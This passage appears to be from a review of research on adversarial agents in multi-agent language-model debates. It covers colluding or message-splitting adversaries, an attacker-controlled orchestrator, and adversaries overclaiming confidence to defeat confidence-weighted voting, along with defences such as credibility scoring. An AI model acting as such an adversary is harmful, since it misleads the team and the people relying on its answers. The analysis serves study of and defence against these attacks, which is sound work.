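In most debates, a script gives every agent the same copy of the adversary's message, so the adversary cannot tell different agents different things. Liu and colleagues allowed this in one test, where three of five agents sent different answers to different team-mates. The team then gave a wrong answer on 5.66% of the tasks it had solved without an attack, compared with 28.30% when the three all supported the same wrong answer. The contradictory messages split the attackers' support among different answers, although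 classical theory treats such messages as a central danger.

The guarantee does not apply to persuadable agents, because it assumes that every non-faulty member follows a set procedure exactly. An honest agent that accepts the adversary's argument starts to support the wrong answer, so the number of members supporting it can grow during the discussion.

Suppose all the honest agents start with the right answer and each has a 25% susceptibility. In a team of four, the adversary alone is below the one-third limit, but together with the agents it persuades it makes up 44% of the team on average. This average share falls below a third only in teams of ten or more. If susceptibility is above one third, the average share stays above the limit at every team size (own calculation).

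The classical guarantee is also about agreement and does little to ensure that the agreed answer is correct. If honest members begin with different answers, a procedure can satisfy the guarantee by bringing them all to the same wrong answer.

### More adversaries in a team of fixed size

Some experiments keep the team the same size and vary the number of adversaries. This also changes the adversaries' share of the team, so these experiments can't show whether the number or the share matters. The results also depend heavily on how the team combines its members' answers.

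For comparison, if a team of five votes once between two options by simple majority, and each honest agent is right 70% of the time, the team's accuracy is 65% with one adversary, 34% with two and zero with three or more (own calculation). If a real team's accuracy hardly changes as adversaries replace honest agents, either the team isn't using a simple majority or the adversaries don't stick to their wrong answers.

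Both explanations apply to the results in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh, 2025). They gave each agent a credibility score, which rose or fell after every question according to the quality of the team's answer and the agent's contribution to it. A coordinating language model used the scores to write the final answer. On mathematics and statistics questions, a team of five stayed within about 2 points of 31% accuracy with one to four adversaries. Simpler ways of combining the answers never exceeded 24%.

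The protection came largely from GPT-4o mini, an outside model that judged both the answers and the contributions. When a much smaller model replaced it on grade-school mathematics problems, accuracy fell by 54%. Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that giving the task directly to a stronger judge might work better than using the team.

Their adversaries also sometimes moved to the right answer during the discussion. On the grade-school problems, a plain majority vote did better than the credibility scores even with three adversaries among the five agents, which would be almost impossible if the adversaries had kept to their wrong answers. The steady 31% is also less impressive because guessing on four-option questions would give 25%, so the adversaries had little accuracy left to reduce.

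Zheng and colleagues tested teams of seven with one to six "malicious" agents and concluded that language-model agents often exceed the one-third limit. But the "malicious" agents ran on a weaker model with the same helpful prompt as the others, so they were not trying to mislead anyone. The researchers chose ten questions per task on which the weaker model tended to do badly.

An initial test on mathematics used six of these weaker agents and one stronger agent, and every agent could read the others' answers. The seven agents averaged 63% before the discussion, and the team's final answer was right on nine of the ten questions. Even if the stronger agent was always right, the other six must have averaged at least about 57% before the discussion (own calculation). The result shows that a team can correct honest mistakes, which is much easier than resisting agents that defend wrong answers.

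Zheng and colleagues then replaced equal voting with a rule that picks the answer whose supporters are most confident on average. The number of supporters matters only in a tie, so one confident agent can overrule six others. When agents stated their own confidence, the fully connected team answered 90% of the mathematics questions correctly but only 30% of a set of safety questions. When the researchers estimated confidence from the models' internal activity, the team answered every question in both sets correctly.

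That robustness came from good confidence estimates, since a majority vote would usually have followed the six weaker agents. If agents report their own confidence, an adversary could always claim to be certain. Estimating confidence from a model's internal activity avoids this, but it requires access to every agent's model, which a team is unlikely to have when an outsider supplies one of them.

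Liu and colleagues also had an orchestrator decide instead of taking a majority vote. In their team of five, adding a second colluding agent raised the share of tasks the team failed but would otherwise have solved only from 14.81% to 16.98%. A third raised it to 28.30%. When the adversaries chose their wrong answers independently, a second raised the share from 7.55% to 11.32% and a third made no difference. Three colluding agents would win almost every majority vote, so the orchestrator must often have sided with the two honest agents.

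Newer models resisted better. With three colluding agents, the loss was 6.90% when every agent ran on GPT-5 and 3.28%, or about two tasks (own calculation), when every agent ran on GPT-6 Astra. However, when the attacker controlled the orchestrator, the team failed every task it had otherwise solved. Adding honest agents would not dilute an adversary in that position, because the orchestrator can ignore all their answers.

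### One adversary in a large open debate

Naming games have involved thousands of agents, but no published experiment appears to have put a single adversary in an open debate of more than ten agents over questions with right answers. The debates of Amayuelas and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues used at most six agents, and the number game of Ju and colleagues used at most nine. Larger experiments used several adversaries, had no right answer or did not have agents exchange arguments.

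Cost is probably one reason. If each of n agents reads every other agent's message, a round involves n(n − 1) readings, which is 30 for a team of six and 2,450 for a team of fifty (own calculation). A developer running fifty agents would probably shorten the messages or limit who reads whom. If each agent read messages from only a few others, fewer agents would read the adversary's messages, but some honest agents would also read fewer messages from team-mates who could contradict the adversary.

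An experimenter could separate the effect of the number of adversaries from that of their share by running the same questions with teams of 5, 10, 20 and 40 agents. One series would keep a single adversary, another would keep one adversary for every five agents, and an all-honest team of each size would provide the baseline. If the harm depends on the adversaries' share, the drop in performance below the baseline should shrink in the first series and stay roughly level in the second. If the adversary's message reaches and persuades agents equally well at every size, much of the drop should remain in the first series.
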